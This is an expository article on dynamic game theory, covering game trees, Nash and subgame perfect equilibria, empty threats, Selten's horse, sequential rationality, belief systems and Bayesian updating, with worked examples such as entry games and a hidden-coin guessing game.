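# Sequential rationality, belief systems and time consistency in dynamic games

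## What does it mean to play a game over time rationally?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome depends on what several decision makers, called players, do. Its noncooperative branch covers cases in which the players cannot sign binding contracts. They may be unable to communicate or, like firms under antitrust law, they may be able to talk but not legally allowed to agree on prices (Bonanno 2015).

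In a dynamic game, such as chess, poker or wage bargaining, players move in some order and may learn things along the way. A rational player needs a good plan at the outset, but at each turn she must also judge what has happened so far, form a view of what the others will do next, and choose the best way to continue. Game theorists call this requirement sequential rationality. It applies even at turns she never expected to have, and most of its difficulties arise there.

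### The game tree

The usual model of a dynamic game is a tree, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and to Harold Kuhn's work in the early 1950s. The tree starts from a single point. Each branch leads from one point to another and represents an action available to the player who moves at the first. Every end point gives a numerical payoff for each player. Some points may represent chance events, such as a roll of dice or a deal of cards, with fixed probabilities that all the players know.

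A payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, for whatever reason. Bonanno illustrates this with the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each secretly pick Split or Steal. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own money never does worse by stealing. But a contestant who likes the equal split best, and would rather see the other paid than have both leave with nothing, does better by splitting, whatever the other does. These two contestants face the same prizes but have different payoffs, so they are playing different games. When outcomes depend on chance or random choices, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

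Players often cannot see everything that has happened in a game. An information set is a set of points in the game that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A poker player who faces a bet is at an information set with a separate point for every hand the opponent might hold. Each point in the set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell points apart. The model represents simultaneous choices by having one player move first in the tree and putting all the points that follow in a single information set of the other player. If every information set contains just one point, as in chess, the game has perfect information.

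An information set covers only what the rules let a player observe, but she may infer more. Suppose player 2 cannot see whether player 1 went left or right but is sure that player 1 always goes left. Player 2 will then act as if player 1 had gone left. This inference rests on a conjecture, meaning a player's probabilities over the other players' strategies, and conjectures can be wrong.

The standard theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what she once knew or did. A player who cannot remember whether she has locked the door, for example, lacks perfect recall. Formally, for each point where a player moves, we can list in order the information sets she has passed through and the actions she took at them. Perfect recall holds if this list is the same for any two points in the same information set.

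### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A pure strategy assigns one action to each of a player's information sets. A behavior strategy assigns each information set a probability distribution over the actions available there, with independent draws at different information sets. With a mixed strategy, the player instead draws a whole pure strategy at random before the game begins. Under perfect recall, behavior and mixed strategies can produce the same probabilities over end points, so theorists mostly work with behavior strategies, which are easier to handle.

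A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Under a given profile, the probability that play reaches a point is the product of the probabilities of all the actions that lead there, including chance moves. The point is on the path if this probability is positive and off the path if it is zero. An information set is on the path if at least one of its points is.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can raise her expected payoff by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a condition on expectations as well as actions. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which John Nash shared with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, described it as an outcome that no player can improve on alone when all players "have correct expectations of each other's strategy".

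### An empty threat

An entrant is deciding whether to enter a market where an incumbent is the only firm. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and chooses between a price war, which gives each firm −1, and accommodation, which gives the entrant 2 and the incumbent 1. Each cell below shows the entrant's payoff first.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
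|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (In, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight) are Nash equilibria. In the second, the entrant expects a price war and prefers 0 to −1, while the incumbent expects no entry and gets 2 whatever it plans to do afterwards. If the incumbent would fight with probability *p*, entering gives the entrant 2 − 3*p* on average, which is no better than staying out when *p* is at least two thirds. Each such *p* gives an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

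They all look wrong for the same reason. If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so a rational incumbent accommodates. The plan to fight is part of the Nash equilibrium only because entry has probability zero there, so the loss from a price war does not affect the incumbent's expected payoff. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. Mäler called threats and promises "empty" when a player has no interest in carrying them out once the time comes.

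The incumbent could make the threat credible, but only by adding a move at the start of the tree, which makes it a different game. For example, before the entrant decides, the incumbent might sign a contract with a third party that requires the incumbent to pay a penalty of more than 2 if it accommodates. Accommodating would then leave it with less than −1, so it would do better to fight, and the entrant would stay out.

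Backward induction removes the empty threat. It starts at the last decision points in the tree, replaces each with the payoffs from the moving player's best action there, and repeats this for the points before them until it reaches the start. In the entry game, the incumbent's best action is to accommodate, so (2, 1) replaces its decision. The entrant then compares 0 from staying out with 2 from entering and enters, which leaves only (In, Accommodate).

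Backward induction always produces at least one solution in a finite game with perfect information, and exactly one if no player is indifferent between any two end points. Ties can lead to several solutions. For example, suppose one person proposes how to share two identical, indivisible objects and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. This game has nine Nash equilibria in pure strategies, some of which rely on absurd rejections, such as turning down an offer of both objects. Backward induction leaves two. The responder is indifferent when offered nothing, so the proposer keeps both objects in the solution where the responder would accept that offer, and each person gets one in the solution where the responder would reject it.

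### Subgames

Solving a game point by point works only if the player who moves always knows which point she is at. To go further, one can solve whole pieces of a game at a time. A subgame is a part of the tree that meets these conditions:

- It starts at a point that is alone in its information set, so the player who moves there knows exactly where play stands.
- It contains every point that can follow and no others.
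- It cuts no information set: if one point of an information set lies inside, they all do.

Without the last condition, players inside the piece would know things they do not know in the full game. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself, so the entry game has two subgames, the full game and the incumbent's decision after entry.

A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. (Out, Fight) fails because fighting is not the incumbent's best action in the subgame after entry. With perfect information and finitely many moves, subgame perfection and backward induction give the same profiles, but subgame perfection also applies when some moves are simultaneous. In one example, Ann can stay home, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or go out, after which she and Bob simultaneously choose between two concerts. If they meet at the first concert, Ann gets 3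 and Bob 1. If they meet at the second, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3. If they miss each other, both get 0. A subgame starts right after Ann goes out, but none starts at either of Bob's two decision points, because they lie in one information set. The subgame has three Nash equilibria: both go to the first concert, both go to the second, or each picks the concert they prefer with probability three quarters, for an expected payoff of three quarters each. Ann goes out in the first case and stays home in the other two. All three give subgame perfect equilibria of the full game, so subgame perfection rules out empty threats but doesn't always give a single prediction.

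Selten introduced this definition in a two-part German article of 1965 on competition among a few firms. The economist David R. Henderson renders its title as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia". Selten first called the concept "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) decided that this name had been premature, because the concept left some difficulties at unreached parts of a game, especially when hidden moves leave the game with few or no subgames other than itself. He renamed it "subgame perfect".

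### Plans for points that the plan rules out

A player's strategy specifies a move at every point where she could have to act, even points that her own earlier moves rule out. In one example, player 1 can stop, for payoffs of 2 to herself and 1 to player 2, or continue. If she continues, player 2 can stop, for (3, 1), or continue. If he continues, player 1 chooses between Left, for (0, 0), and Right, for (1, 2). By backward induction, she would choose Right at the end, so he would continue, and she would end up with 1. She therefore stops at the start and gets 2, but her strategy still specifies Right at the end.

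Unlike an ordinary plan, her strategy must still include an action, Right, at a point that her decision to stop has made unreachable. The analysis needs this action because player 2's choice depends on what he expects her to do there. If he expected Left, he would stop, and she would do better to continue at the outset and collect 3. She stops at the outset because he expects Right.

One can read the entry as player 1's own plan, in case she reaches that point after a slip, or as what player 2 expects of her. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that an equilibrium strategy is a plan of action together with the considerations that make the plan optimal, and in this example player 2's expectation is one of those considerations. Under the second reading, it is odd to speak of "choosing a strategy", because a player cannot choose what others believe about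 her. With three or more players, that reading also implies that everybody else expects the same thing of her, since the strategy has only a single entry at that point.

Bonanno (2022), in *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games*, illustrated this last point with a three-player example from earlier work. Player 1 makes her move because she believes player 3 would go left, and player 2 makes his because he believes player 3 would go right. Player 3 never gets to move, so neither of them finds out who was mistaken. Both act sensibly on their beliefs, but no single strategy for player 3 matches both. Bonanno therefore leaves out choices at unreached points and models only the actions that players take and the beliefs on which they take them. Most of the theory keeps full strategies, and so assumes that the other players agree about what a player who never moves would have done. More strangely,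 it also assumes that players expect the solution to be followed even after someone has departed from it. In the stopping game, if player 1 continues, player 2 has just seen her depart from the solution, yet under subgame perfection he still expects her to follow it from then on. Theorists disagree about whether players who reason carefully must expect this.

### Beliefs about the past

When moves are hidden, a player also needs a view of what has already happened: a belief, which is a probability for each point in the information set where she finds herself. If that information set is on the path, Bayes' rule supplies the belief. For two events *A* and *B*, where *B* has positive probability,

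P(*A* given *B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*B*).

In a variant of the entry game, chance first makes the entrant strong, with probability 1/4, or weak, with probability 3/4. The incumbent sees whether the entrant comes in but not which kind it is, so its information set after entry has two points. Suppose it conjectures that a strong entrant always comes in and a weak one does so a third of the time. Of twelve potential entrants, three are strong and all of them enter, while nine are weak and three of them enter. Half of the six that enter are strong, so after entry the incumbent should raise its probability of "strong" from 1/4 to 1/2. In Bayes' rule, the probability of entry is 1 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the probability of "strong" given entry is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2.

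The answer depends on the conjecture. If the incumbent thinks that weak entrants always come in as well, it learns nothing from entry and the probability stays at 1/4. If it thinks that neither kind ever enters, the probability of entry is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. An entrant may still turn up, and the incumbent then has to choose between fighting and accommodating without a belief derived from Bayes' rule. Game theorists call it updating when a player applies Bayes' rule after an event that had positive probability, and revision when she has to form a new belief after an event to which she had given probability zero.

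A theory of rational play over time has to explain where players' beliefs come from, which is hardest after a surprise. It also has to specify when a belief about the past determines what a player should expect next. For example, an incumbent that has become sure its rival is weak may still not know how a weak rival would respond to a price war. Players can also update badly, for instance by keeping a conjecture that the moves they have just seen contradict. This raises the question of how such errors affect their later choices and the plan they made at the start.

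## Why is subgame perfection too weak when moves are hidden?

Subgame perfection tests a strategy profile only in subgames, and a subgame cannot split an information set. When moves are hidden, information sets often span so much of the tree that the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, sees this as the real trouble with the concept, which allows too many profiles rather than too few.

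The entry game with strong and weak entrants has this feature. A strong entrant knows that it is strong, so its decision point is alone in its information set. But the part of the tree that starts there is not a subgame, because it contains only one of the two points that the incumbent cannot tell apart after entry. Poker has the same feature on a larger scale. Each deal starts its own branch, but information sets include points from different branches because players cannot see each other's cards.

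### Two ways into a market

A small change to a game can make subgame perfection ineffective. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, gives player 1 in an entry-type game a second way to enter, with the same payoffs as the first, and assumes that player 2 cannot see which one player 1 has used. Subgame perfection then no longer rules out the threat that it removed from the original game.

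The version below works the same way but has different payoffs for the two ways of entering. The entrant's payoff is listed first. The incumbent sees whether the entrant has entered, but not how.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In1** | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| **In2** | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

(Out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium for the same reasons as in the original entry game. Here it is also subgame perfect. The two points after entry lie in one information set, so no subgame can start at either of them. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

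Yet the incumbent is better off accommodating however the entrant comes in. After In1 it gets 0 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, and after In2 it gets 1 and −1. If it could observe which way the entrant came in, there would be a subgame after each, the incumbent would accommodate in both, and the entrant would choose In1 and get 3. When the incumbent cannot observe this, those subgames do not exist, so subgame perfection does not rule out the empty threat to fight, even though the hidden information would not change the incumbent's choice.

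Whether (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect even depends on how the modeller draws the entrant's choice. Suppose the entrant first decides between in and out and then, if in, picks In1 or In2 without the incumbent seeing which. The entrant knows it has come in when it makes the second choice, so a subgame starts there, containing that choice and the incumbent's reply. The incumbent does better with Accommodate against either In1 or In2, so the subgame's only Nash equilibrium is (In1, Accommodate). This is worth 3 to the entrant, so it comes in. The firms have the same options, information and payoffs in both trees, but (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect in only one of them.

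Bonanno distinguishes choices from strategies to explain how such a bad move can be part of an equilibrium. Once the incumbent has to act, choosing Fight is strictly worse than choosing Accommodate. But Fight is not strictly worse as a strategy, because the two strategies give the incumbent the same payoff if the entrant stays out.

Excluding any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse is only a partial repair. It would remove Fight, but it fails in a game where how good a move is depends on what another player will do next.

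### Selten's horse

Selten gave such a game in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, and it later became known as Selten's horse. Player 1 goes Across or Down. If she goes Across, player 2 sees this and also chooses between Across and Down. If both go Across, the game ends. If either goes Down, player 3 has to choose Left or Right without knowing which of them did it. Mailath (2023), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, lists these payoffs:

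| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | Across | no move | 1, 1, 1 |
| Across | Down | Left | 0, 0, 1 |
| Across | Down | Right | 4, 4, 0 |
| Down | no move | Left | 0, 0, 0 |
| Down | no move | Right | 3, 3, 2 |

The profile (Down, Across, Right) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 3 expects player 1 to go Down, so she chooses Right and gets 2 instead of 0. Player 1 gets 3 and would get only 1 by going Across, since player 2 would then go Across too. Player 2 never moves, so changing his plan would not affect his payoff.

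It is also subgame perfect. Player 2 always knows where he is when he moves, but the part of the tree that starts with his decision contains only one of player 3's two decision points. Only the start of the game comes before both, so the whole game is again the only subgame.

Now suppose player 1 goes Across instead. Player 2's plan is to go Across as well, for a payoff of 1. But player 3 cannot see that player 1 has deviated, so she will still choose Right, and player 2 would get 4 by going Down. His planned move is a mistake given player 3's strategy, and the equilibrium depends on it. If player 1 expected him to go Down, she would go Across and get 4 instead of 3. More generally, if player 2 goes Across with probability *p*, player 1 expects 4 − 3*p* from going Across, so she goes Down only if *p* is at least one third. Each such *p* gives a Nash equilibrium with the same fault.

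Player 2 might defend the plan by doubting that player 3 will follow it. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*, point out that once play reaches him, the belief that everyone follows this equilibrium has proved false. Across would be worthwhile only if he thought player 3 goes Left with probability at least three quarters, because Down gives him 4 times the probability of Right. But he has only to trust player 3, who does not know that anything has happened and so has no reason to change her mind, whereas in the stopping game of the previous section player 2 had to trust the future play of the person who had just departed from the solution.

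Eliminating strategies that never do better than an alternative doesn't help either. Across is better for player 2 than Down if player 3 goes Left and worse if she goes Right, so neither move can be eliminated in advance. To find the mistake, we have to hold player 3's strategy fixed and ask which move is best for player 2 at his decision node.

The horse has a second family of Nash equilibria, in which players 1 and 2 both go Across and player 3 would go Left with probability at least three quarters. Neither player 1 nor player 2 then gains by going Down, so player 2's plan is sound. All three players get 1 in these equilibria, compared with 3, 3 and 2 in the faulty ones. The objection to the faulty profile therefore does not concern the players' welfare. They would all be glad if player 2 could commit to going Across, but the rules do not allow it. Selten's own remedy was to assume that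 every player makes small mistakes, an idea known as trembling-hand perfection.

### A guess that depends on a sale

Backward induction relies on the fact that, in games with perfect information, the best action at a point depends only on what can follow it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show that this no longer holds when moves are hidden.

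A fair coin is tossed, and only player 1 sees the result. She can sell the coin, which is worth 0.5 to her if it shows heads and −0.5 if tails, or she can let player 2 guess the result. She gains 1 if he guesses wrong and loses 1 if he guesses right. The game is zero-sum. How often should he guess heads?

If player 2 guesses heads with probability *q*, letting him guess is worth 1 − 2*q* to player 1 when the coin shows heads and 2*q* − 1 when it shows tails. She sells when the sale is worth more. If he always guesses heads, she sells on heads for 0.5 and lets him guess on tails for 1, an average of 0.75. If he always guesses tails, she lets him guess on heads for 1 and sells on tails for −0.5, an average of 0.25. In general, her best average is the distance between *q* and 1/4. Player 2 should therefore guess heads with probability 1/4, which makes selling and letting him guess equally good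 for her whichever side the coin shows, and holds her average to 0. He cannot push it lower, because she can always sell, which averages 0.

If the sale values are swapped, so that the coin is worth −0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, the same calculation gives *q* = 3/4. Everything that can happen after player 1 lets player 2 guess is the same as before, but the right way to guess is different because it depends on the payoffs from a sale that did not take place.

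Player 2's belief about the coin does not explain the difference. Both before and after the swap, he is willing to mix his guesses only if he thinks heads and tails are equally likely when he is asked to guess. With that belief, every way of guessing gives him an expected payoff of 0. But if he guessed heads with anything other than the equilibrium probability, player 1 would want to change when she sells. For instance, if he guessed heads half the time, she would sell every head for 0.5 and break even on tails, for an average of 0.25.

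Player 2 takes just as much risk if he fixes a conjecture about player 1 and plays the best reply to it, a procedure Brown and Sandholm call "unsafe". In a provisional solution of their example, player 1 lets him guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Heads then has probability 3/5 when he is asked to guess, so his best reply is to guess heads every time. Player 1 can exploit this by letting him guess only when the coin lands tails.

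Programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, faced this problem because the game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work out in detail beforehand. Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at it, used Brown and Sandholm's methods as a key component. These methods recompute the strategy for one part of the game during play, while allowing for what the opponent could have earned in other parts of the game.

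### Making beliefs part of the solution

The faults in the first two games can be found without beliefs about past moves. In the entry game, fighting is worse whichever way the entrant came in, and in the horse, player 2 knows which node he is at. Usually, though, the best action depends on beliefs. Suppose the incumbent gets 1 instead of −1 from fighting an entrant that has used In1, with all other payoffs as before. Fighting is now better than accommodating after In1 (1 against 0) and worse after In2 (−1 against 1). If the incumbent gives In1 probability *m*, its expected payoff is 2*m* − 1 from fighting and 1 − *m* from accommodating, so it should fight only if *m* is at least two thirds. But entry has probability zero under the profile (Out, Fight), so Bayes' rule does not determine *m*.

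According to Van Damme, the obstacle to extending backward induction is that the expected payoff at an information set with several points may be undefined, and without it one cannot require a best action there. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by specifying beliefs along with strategies. They also named the requirement of sequential rationality, under which each decision must be "part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game".

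A belief system μ assigns a probability μ(*x*) to every point *x* where a player moves, and these probabilities add up to 1 within each information set. An assessment (σ, μ) consists of a profile σ of behavior strategies and a belief system μ.

Take an information set *h* and the player who moves there. For a point *x* in *h* and an end point *z* that can follow it, let P(*z* given *x*) be the product of the probabilities, under σ and any chance moves, of the actions that lead from *x* to *z*. Let *u*(*z*) be the mover's payoff at *z*. Her expected payoff at *h* is

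*U*(σ, μ, *h*) = Σ μ(*x*) × P(*z* given *x*) × *u*(*z*),

where the sum runs over every *x* in *h* and every *z* that can follow it. The assessment is sequentially rational at *h* if

*U*(σ, μ, *h*) ≥ *U*(σ′, μ, *h*)

for every profile σ′ that differs from σ only in the mover's own strategy. It is sequentially rational if this holds at every information set of every player.

In the formula, the belief system covers the mover's uncertainty about what has already happened, and the strategy profile σ covers what will happen next. The mover uses σ to predict the others' later moves even at an information set that play could reach only if somebody had departed from σ. Subgame perfection also rests on this assumption that people expect the solution to be followed after a surprise.

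The inequality compares whole plans for the rest of the game, so it can fail even when no change to the next action alone would help. In one of Mailath's examples, player 1 can stop at once for a payoff of 5 or continue. If she continues, player 2 can end the game, leaving player 1 with 1, or let her choose between 0 and 10. Suppose player 1 plans to stop at once and to choose 0 if she reaches the last move, while player 2 plans to continue. Changing only her first action would lower player 1's payoff from 5 to 0, but changing both actions would raise it to 10, so her plan is not sequentially rational at the start.

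In a game with perfect information, every information set has one node, so the belief system adds nothing and sequential rationality is equivalent to subgame perfection. Mailath states that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the sequential rationality inequality holds at every information set on the path of play, with beliefs taken from Bayes' rule. Kreps and Wilson also required it to hold off the path.

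### The definition at work

In the two-way entry game, let *m* again be the incumbent's probability for In1 after entry. With the original payoffs, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 0 × *m* + 1 × (1 − *m*) = 1 − *m* from accommodating, which is never below 0. Fighting is not a best choice under any belief, so (Out, Fight) is not sequentially rational. Since the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 0 from Out, 3 from In1 and 2 from In2, and the only sequentially rational profile is (In1, Accommodate). If the incumbent instead gets 1 from fighting after In1, (Out, Fight) is sequentially rational when *m* is at least two thirds. A prediction then requires a view on what the incumbent would believe after unexpected entry.

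In the horse, player 2's information set has a single point, which must get probability 1. Given that player 3 goes Right, player 2 gets 4 from Down and 1 from Across, so (Down, Across, Right) is not sequentially rational at his information set. The related equilibria in which player 2 goes Across with probability one third or more also fail there, because any weight on Across lowers his expected payoff.

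The equilibria in which players 1 and 2 both go Across depend on player 3's beliefs. Let *k* be the probability she assigns, if she has to move, to player 1 having gone Down. Her expected payoff is 1 − *k* from Left and 2*k* from Right. She is willing to go Left for certain only if *k* is at most one third, and to mix between Left and Right only if *k* is exactly one third. Play does not reach her in these equilibria, so Bayes' rule does not determine whether *k* should be that low.

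Sequential rationality on its own also allows profiles that are not even Nash equilibria. Take the profile (Across, Down, Right), and let player 3 be certain that player 1 went Down. Right is then her best choice, for an expected payoff of 2. Player 2 gets 4 from Down, against 1 from Across, and player 1 gets 4 from Across, against 3 from Down. Every player's plan is the best available given the beliefs, so the assessment is sequentially rational. But if everyone follows the profile, it is player 2 who goes Down, and player 3 gets 0 from Right when Left would have given her 1. The profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. It is still sequentially rational because the definition takes the belief system as given and does not require player 3's beliefs to agree with the players' strategies.

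## How do strategies and information determine what a player believes?

In the last example, player 3's belief did not match the players' strategies. The natural fix is to calculate beliefs from the strategy profile wherever possible.

A profile σ gives each point *x* a probability P(*x*) that play reaches it. With perfect recall, no path passes through the same information set twice, so the probability P(*h*) of reaching an information set *h* is the sum of P(*x*) over its points. The belief that σ induces at *h* is

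μ(*x*) = P(*x*) / P(*h*).

This is Bayes' rule without the likelihood term, which equals 1 because a player who is at *x* is certainly in *h*. In Selten's horse, the profile (Across, Down, Right) gives probability 0 to the point after player 1's Down and probability 1 to the point after player 2's Down. Player 3 must then be certain that player 2 went Down, so Right is no longer optimal for her.

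### A coin that Alice can turn over

*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) analyses a small game that has both a chance move and a mixed strategy. In a version with a coin as the hidden state, chance tosses a fair coin and only Alice sees the result. She either keeps the coin as it lies or turns it over. Bob sees which she does, but not the coin, and then guesses which side is up. He loses nothing if he is right. If he is wrong, he loses 2 when the coin shows heads and 1 when it shows tails. Alice gains whatever Bob loses, and Bob also gives her a small bonus, say 1/6, if she keeps the coin.

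Suppose Alice keeps heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. Bob could then be at any of four points.

| Coin lands | Alice | Coin now shows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | keeps | heads | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Tails | keeps | tails | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Heads | turns | tails | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Tails | turns | heads | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |

The first two points form Bob's information set after Alice keeps the coin, and the last two form his information set after she turns it. Play reaches each set with probability 1/2. In both, the probability that heads is up is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. On average, Bob then loses 2 × 1/3 if he guesses tails and 1 × 2/3 if he guesses heads, so he is indifferent.

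If Alice always kept the coin, Bob would give heads probability 1/2 after seeing her keep it, and he would guess heads. Both points after a turn would have probability zero, so the formula would give 0/0.

### Weak consistency

An assessment is weakly consistent if, at every information set *h* that play reaches with positive probability, the belief assigned to each node *x* in *h* equals P(*x*)/P(*h*). Weak consistency does not restrict beliefs at other information sets. An assessment that is both sequentially rational and weakly consistent is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Its strategies always form a Nash equilibrium, because on the path of play they are optimal given the correct beliefs.

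Weak consistency does not restrict some beliefs that the strategies determine. Suppose a rival has secretly built a large plant with probability 1/4, and a firm plans to stay out of the market. If the firm enters after all, it must choose between a large and a small launch without knowing whether the rival has built the plant. This decision has probability zero under the firm's plan, so weak consistency allows the firm to be certain, once it has entered, that the rival has built. But only the firm has deviated from its plan, and its own entry is no evidence about the plant, so its belief that the rival has built should remain 1/4.

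Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, describes a standard way to close this gap, which he calls augmented weak consistency. At each information set, the Bayesian formula must also hold after any change in the mover's own strategy that makes the set reachable. If the firm entered with probability *e*, the formula would give

(*e* × 1/4) / (*e* × 1/4 + *e* × 3/4) = 1/4

for every positive *e*. The firm must therefore believe that the rival has built with probability 1/4.

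The same cancellation works in general. The probability of reaching *x* is the product of two numbers: *own*(*x*), the probability of the mover's own actions on the way to *x*, and *rest*(*x*), the probability of everyone else's actions, including chance. Under perfect recall, the mover has taken the same actions at the same information sets on the way to every point in *h*. So *own*(*x*) is the same number throughout *h* and drops out, leaving

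μ(*x*) = *rest*(*x*) / Σ *rest*(*y*),

where the sum runs over every point *y* in *h*. The formula works whenever the other players' strategies and chance allow play to reach *h*, whatever the mover planned.

Without perfect recall, a player's belief can depend on her own strategy. If she cannot remember whether she locked the door, her information set contains nodes that follow different actions of her own, so her belief has to depend on the probability her strategy assigned to locking it.

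The formula also implies that if a person plays only against chance, and every chance outcome has positive probability, she has a belief at every information set she can reach, even after she abandons her own plan. When there are other players, the formula can fail to give her a belief only if one of them departs from σ.

### Information as a set of strategy profiles

Information can also be described in terms of strategy profiles instead of points. A player whose turn has come has learned that the actual profile is one that would bring play to that turn. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, writes S(*h*) for the set of such profiles and calls it the strategic-form information set.

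In the stopping game of the first section, player 1 chooses at the start and again at the end, and player 2 chooses once in between. Each turn offers two actions, so there are eight profiles of pure strategies. All eight are possible at the start. When player 2 moves, only the four in which player 1 continues remain possible. Two remain at player 1's last turn, and they differ only in whether she goes Left or Right. A player learns by ruling out profiles. If one of her turns comes after another, the profiles still possible at the later turn are a strict subset of those possible at the earlier one. If neither turn can follow the other, no profile is possible at both.

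Bayes' rule now amounts to discarding the profiles outside S(*h*) and rescaling the rest. If *p* gives the probability of each profile before play, then for a profile *s* in S(*h*),

*p*(*s* given S(*h*)) = *p*(*s*) / *p*(S(*h*)).

The belief about a point is the total probability of the profiles in S(*h*) that lead to it, which gives the same numbers as before.

Under perfect recall, at any of a player's own turns, S(*h*) contains every combination of her strategies and the others' strategy profiles that appear in it. Her own moves therefore give her no information about theirs, which is why her own probabilities canceled.

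A player's beliefs about two other players' strategies can be correlated even when those players randomise independently. In one of Watson's examples, player 1 chooses *a*, *b* or *c*. After *a*, player 2 chooses *x* or *y*, and player 3 moves only after *y*. After *b* or *c*, player 2 chooses *w* or *z*, and player 3 moves only after *z*. Player 3 cannot tell which of the three routes led to her turn. Suppose player 1 picks each action with probability 1/3 and player 2 picks each of his with probability 1/2. Before play starts, *z* has probability 1/2 whatever player 1 does. At player 3's turn, the three routes are equally likely. If player 1 chose *b* or *c*, player 2 must have planned *z*, but if she chose *a*, the probability that he planned *z* is still 1/2. Player 3 therefore assigns *z* an overall probability of 5/6.

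### One distribution for past and future

Watson uses these sets to combine what a player believes about the past with what she expects next. At each of her information sets *h*, a player has an appraisal, which is a probability distribution over complete strategy profiles. The appraisal puts probability one on S(*h*), and under it her own strategy is independent of everyone else's. Each player also has an initial appraisal from before the first move, and in equilibrium all the initial appraisals equal the equilibrium profile.

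Any assessment (σ, μ) can be turned into appraisals. The appraisal at an information set is an average of profiles, one for each point *x* in the set, weighted by μ(*x*). The profile for *x* is σ, changed only so that the actions leading to *x* have probability 1. In the equilibrium of the horse where players 1 and 2 both go Across and player 3 would go Left, let *k* again be player 3's probability that player 1 went Down. Her appraisal puts probability *k* on (Down, Across, Left) and 1 − *k* on (Across, Down, Left).

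Not every appraisal can be converted back into an assessment, because appraisals can express more. When an assessment is converted into an appraisal, every profile in the average copies its later moves from σ, whatever point it leads to. Watson therefore observes that an assessment, even before any condition is imposed on beliefs, assumes that what a player expects to happen next is independent of what she has seen so far. An assessment also forces all players to expect the same later moves.

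In the stopping game, if player 1 departs from her plan and continues, player 2 still expects Right at the end under σ. His information set has a single point, so an assessment cannot represent a belief that someone who has departed from the plan once may do so again.

An appraisal can record it as a probability *w* that she goes Left. Player 2 gets 1 from stopping and 2(1 − *w*) from continuing, so he stops if *w* is above one half, and player 1 then gains from her departure. Watson does not argue that player 2 should think this way. He prefers to start with beliefs without hidden assumptions and then add explicit assumptions, such as his plain consistency condition, under which players update separately on separate matters.

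### Beliefs that everyone shares

In a long game with many information sets, it is easier to follow a single belief as it changes. A common definition requires players to use Bayes' rule whenever it applies. According to *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020), a player at any history, on or off the path, updates by Bayes' rule if the next observation had positive probability given that history. Otherwise, the player may adopt any new belief, and Bayesian updating resumes from that belief.

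Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, split each player's information into a common part, which everyone has, and a private part. In their model, each player has a private state that changes over time, and everyone sees all past actions and some noisy public signals. All players can compute the same probabilities for the private states from the common information. The random influences on different players are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others from her own state, and her belief about them is this common belief, whatever strategy she uses.

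Players update the common belief about one player by multiplying three numbers for each state she might be in: the previous probability of that state, the probability of the public signal in that state, and the probability that she takes the observed action in that state. They then rescale the products to add up to 1 and account for any change of state. The third number comes from her strategy, so what others learn from an action depends on what they think her strategy is.

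Their example is a channel shared by two senders. Each can store one data packet, and in every period a new packet arrives for each with probability 1/2. A new packet is lost if the sender's store is full. A packet goes through if only one sender transmits, but if both do, the packets collide and stay in their stores. Both senders see who transmitted, but neither sees whether the other has a packet. Suppose that a sender has a packet with probability 1/2 and stays silent. What probability should the other assign to that sender having a packet in the next period?

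If a packet arrives with probability 1/2 each period and the sender always transmits when she has one, silence means that her store is empty, so the probability that she has a packet next period is 1/2. If she transmits only half the time, the probability that she was holding a packet while silent is 1/3, and the chance of a new arrival raises the probability that she has one next period to 2/3. If she never transmits, silence is uninformative, and the probability that she has a packet next period is 3/4.

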